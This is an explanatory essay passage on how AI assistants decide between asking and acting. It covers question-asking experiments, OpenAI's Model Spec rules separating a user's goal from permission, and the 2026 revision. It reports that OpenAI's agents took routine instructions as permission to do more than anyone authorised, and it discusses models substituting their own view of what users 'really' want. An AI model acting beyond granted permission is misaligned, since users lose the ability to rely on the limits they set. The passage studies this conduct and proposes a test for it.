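The models also received different evidence in the two experiments. In the first, every wrong guess about Lisa's instructions produced an error message. In the second, Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, so it rarely had to guess. To discover that Lisa was unreliable, it would have had to compare each of her answers with the guess it would otherwise have made. Asking the models for confidence ratings during the second experiment would show whether they still noticed that she was unreliable.

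Gemini asked a question almost every time it lacked a detail but still got about one structure in seven wrong, so it must have made building mistakes even when it had all the information it needed.

People did somewhat better than the models at choosing whom to ask, although the comparison is loose. In an earlier study with the same instructions, participants who asked at least one question asked about 37 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 28 per cent of Pia's. Asking took only the effort of typing, and nobody answered the questions. Like the models, these participants asked Pia many unnecessary questions.

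The figures for the second experiment appear to come from only four sessions per model, and newer models may do better. The penalty for asking a question also clearly affects how often models ask. In a pilot with no penalty, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction. An assistant that asks too much or too little may therefore be responding to how heavily its developer penalizes questions, in addition to any failure to understand the user.

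### When a goal does not confer permission

The choice between acting and asking arises only for things the assistant is allowed to do. OpenAI's 2025 rules require a model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and to consider goals that the user hasn't stated. For instance, a user who pastes in an error message without comment probably wants an explanation. But the model must not pursue those goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague itself, even if the user obviously wants the conflict to end.

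For longer tasks, OpenAI requires the model and the user to share an understanding of what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the model to "book everything" through a saved travel account. Despite this general permission, the model should first ask one question to confirm a few assumptions, including a budget of $4,000, because mistakes could be expensive.

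This shared understanding doesn't have to be stated. When OpenAI added the rule in September 2025, its *Model Release Notes* described the agreement as "explicit or implicit". A programmer who switches on a setting that applies code changes automatically has agreed to such changes without saying so. Once the limits are set, however, the 2025 version requires the model to ask for approval before going outside them, even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest.

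How much an implied wish counts also depends on the rule it conflicts with. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and a user can override the lowest kind, called guidelines, by implication alone. Someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Users can override rules one step higher, at the *user level*, only with an explicit instruction, and they can't override rules at the top, or *root level*, at all.

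OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026, after several smaller updates. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the rule about controlling side effects has moved from the root level to the user level. Users can now switch it off, but only by saying so explicitly, not by hinting. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also includes an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference.

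OpenAI's updated Model Spec is built around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models must do more than interpret specific instructions, because they will encounter situations the instructions don't cover. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes two ways a model can fail. It can follow instructions only literally, which makes it least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, or it can privately decide what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with its own.

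According to OpenAI, a model may predict what a user would decide on reflection, but must not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so and leave the choice to them. So the assistant should mention to Esther that the table is now too large, even if it is sure what she will say.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people intend and prefer. According to Mowshowitz, models should adapt to what they know about a user without overgeneralising from it, revealing private information or letting it override the details of a request. This addresses the difficulty that Lin and colleagues found with the cheap JetBlue flight. An assistant that has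 booked JetBlue five times might reasonably suggest it again, but when the user asks for the cheapest flight, it should book that one even if it is with another airline.

Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue, with OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which consists of principles and rules of action. He thinks the latest revision has, if anything, widened the difference. This could matter when a model infers permission. A rule against messaging the user's colleague applies however confident the model is that it has permission. A model that relies on good character has to use judgement instead, which may work better in unforeseen situations but makes its behaviour harder to predict.

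Strict limits can also leave the user worse off. Suppose the restaurant will charge Esther for the empty seat unless someone changes the booking within ten minutes, and she isn't answering her phone. The assistant is almost certain that she would approve the change, but she told it to change nothing without asking. Under the 2025 rule, it has to let her pay. The argument for accepting such losses is that Esther can then rely on the limits she sets, even when the assistant is confident and wrong. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the *Model Spec* are so easy that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and a worked example would probably help with this one.

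The rules also describe what OpenAI wants its models to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The company acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the document (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorised.

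None of the experiments above can detect this kind of error, because they don't vary permission separately from the goal. A suitable test would keep Esther's goal the same and change only what she allows. In one version she would add, "Do whatever you need to with the booking", and in the other, "Don't change anything without asking me." An assistant that changes the booking in both versions is treating her goal as permission, while one that asks in both is ignoring the permission she gave.
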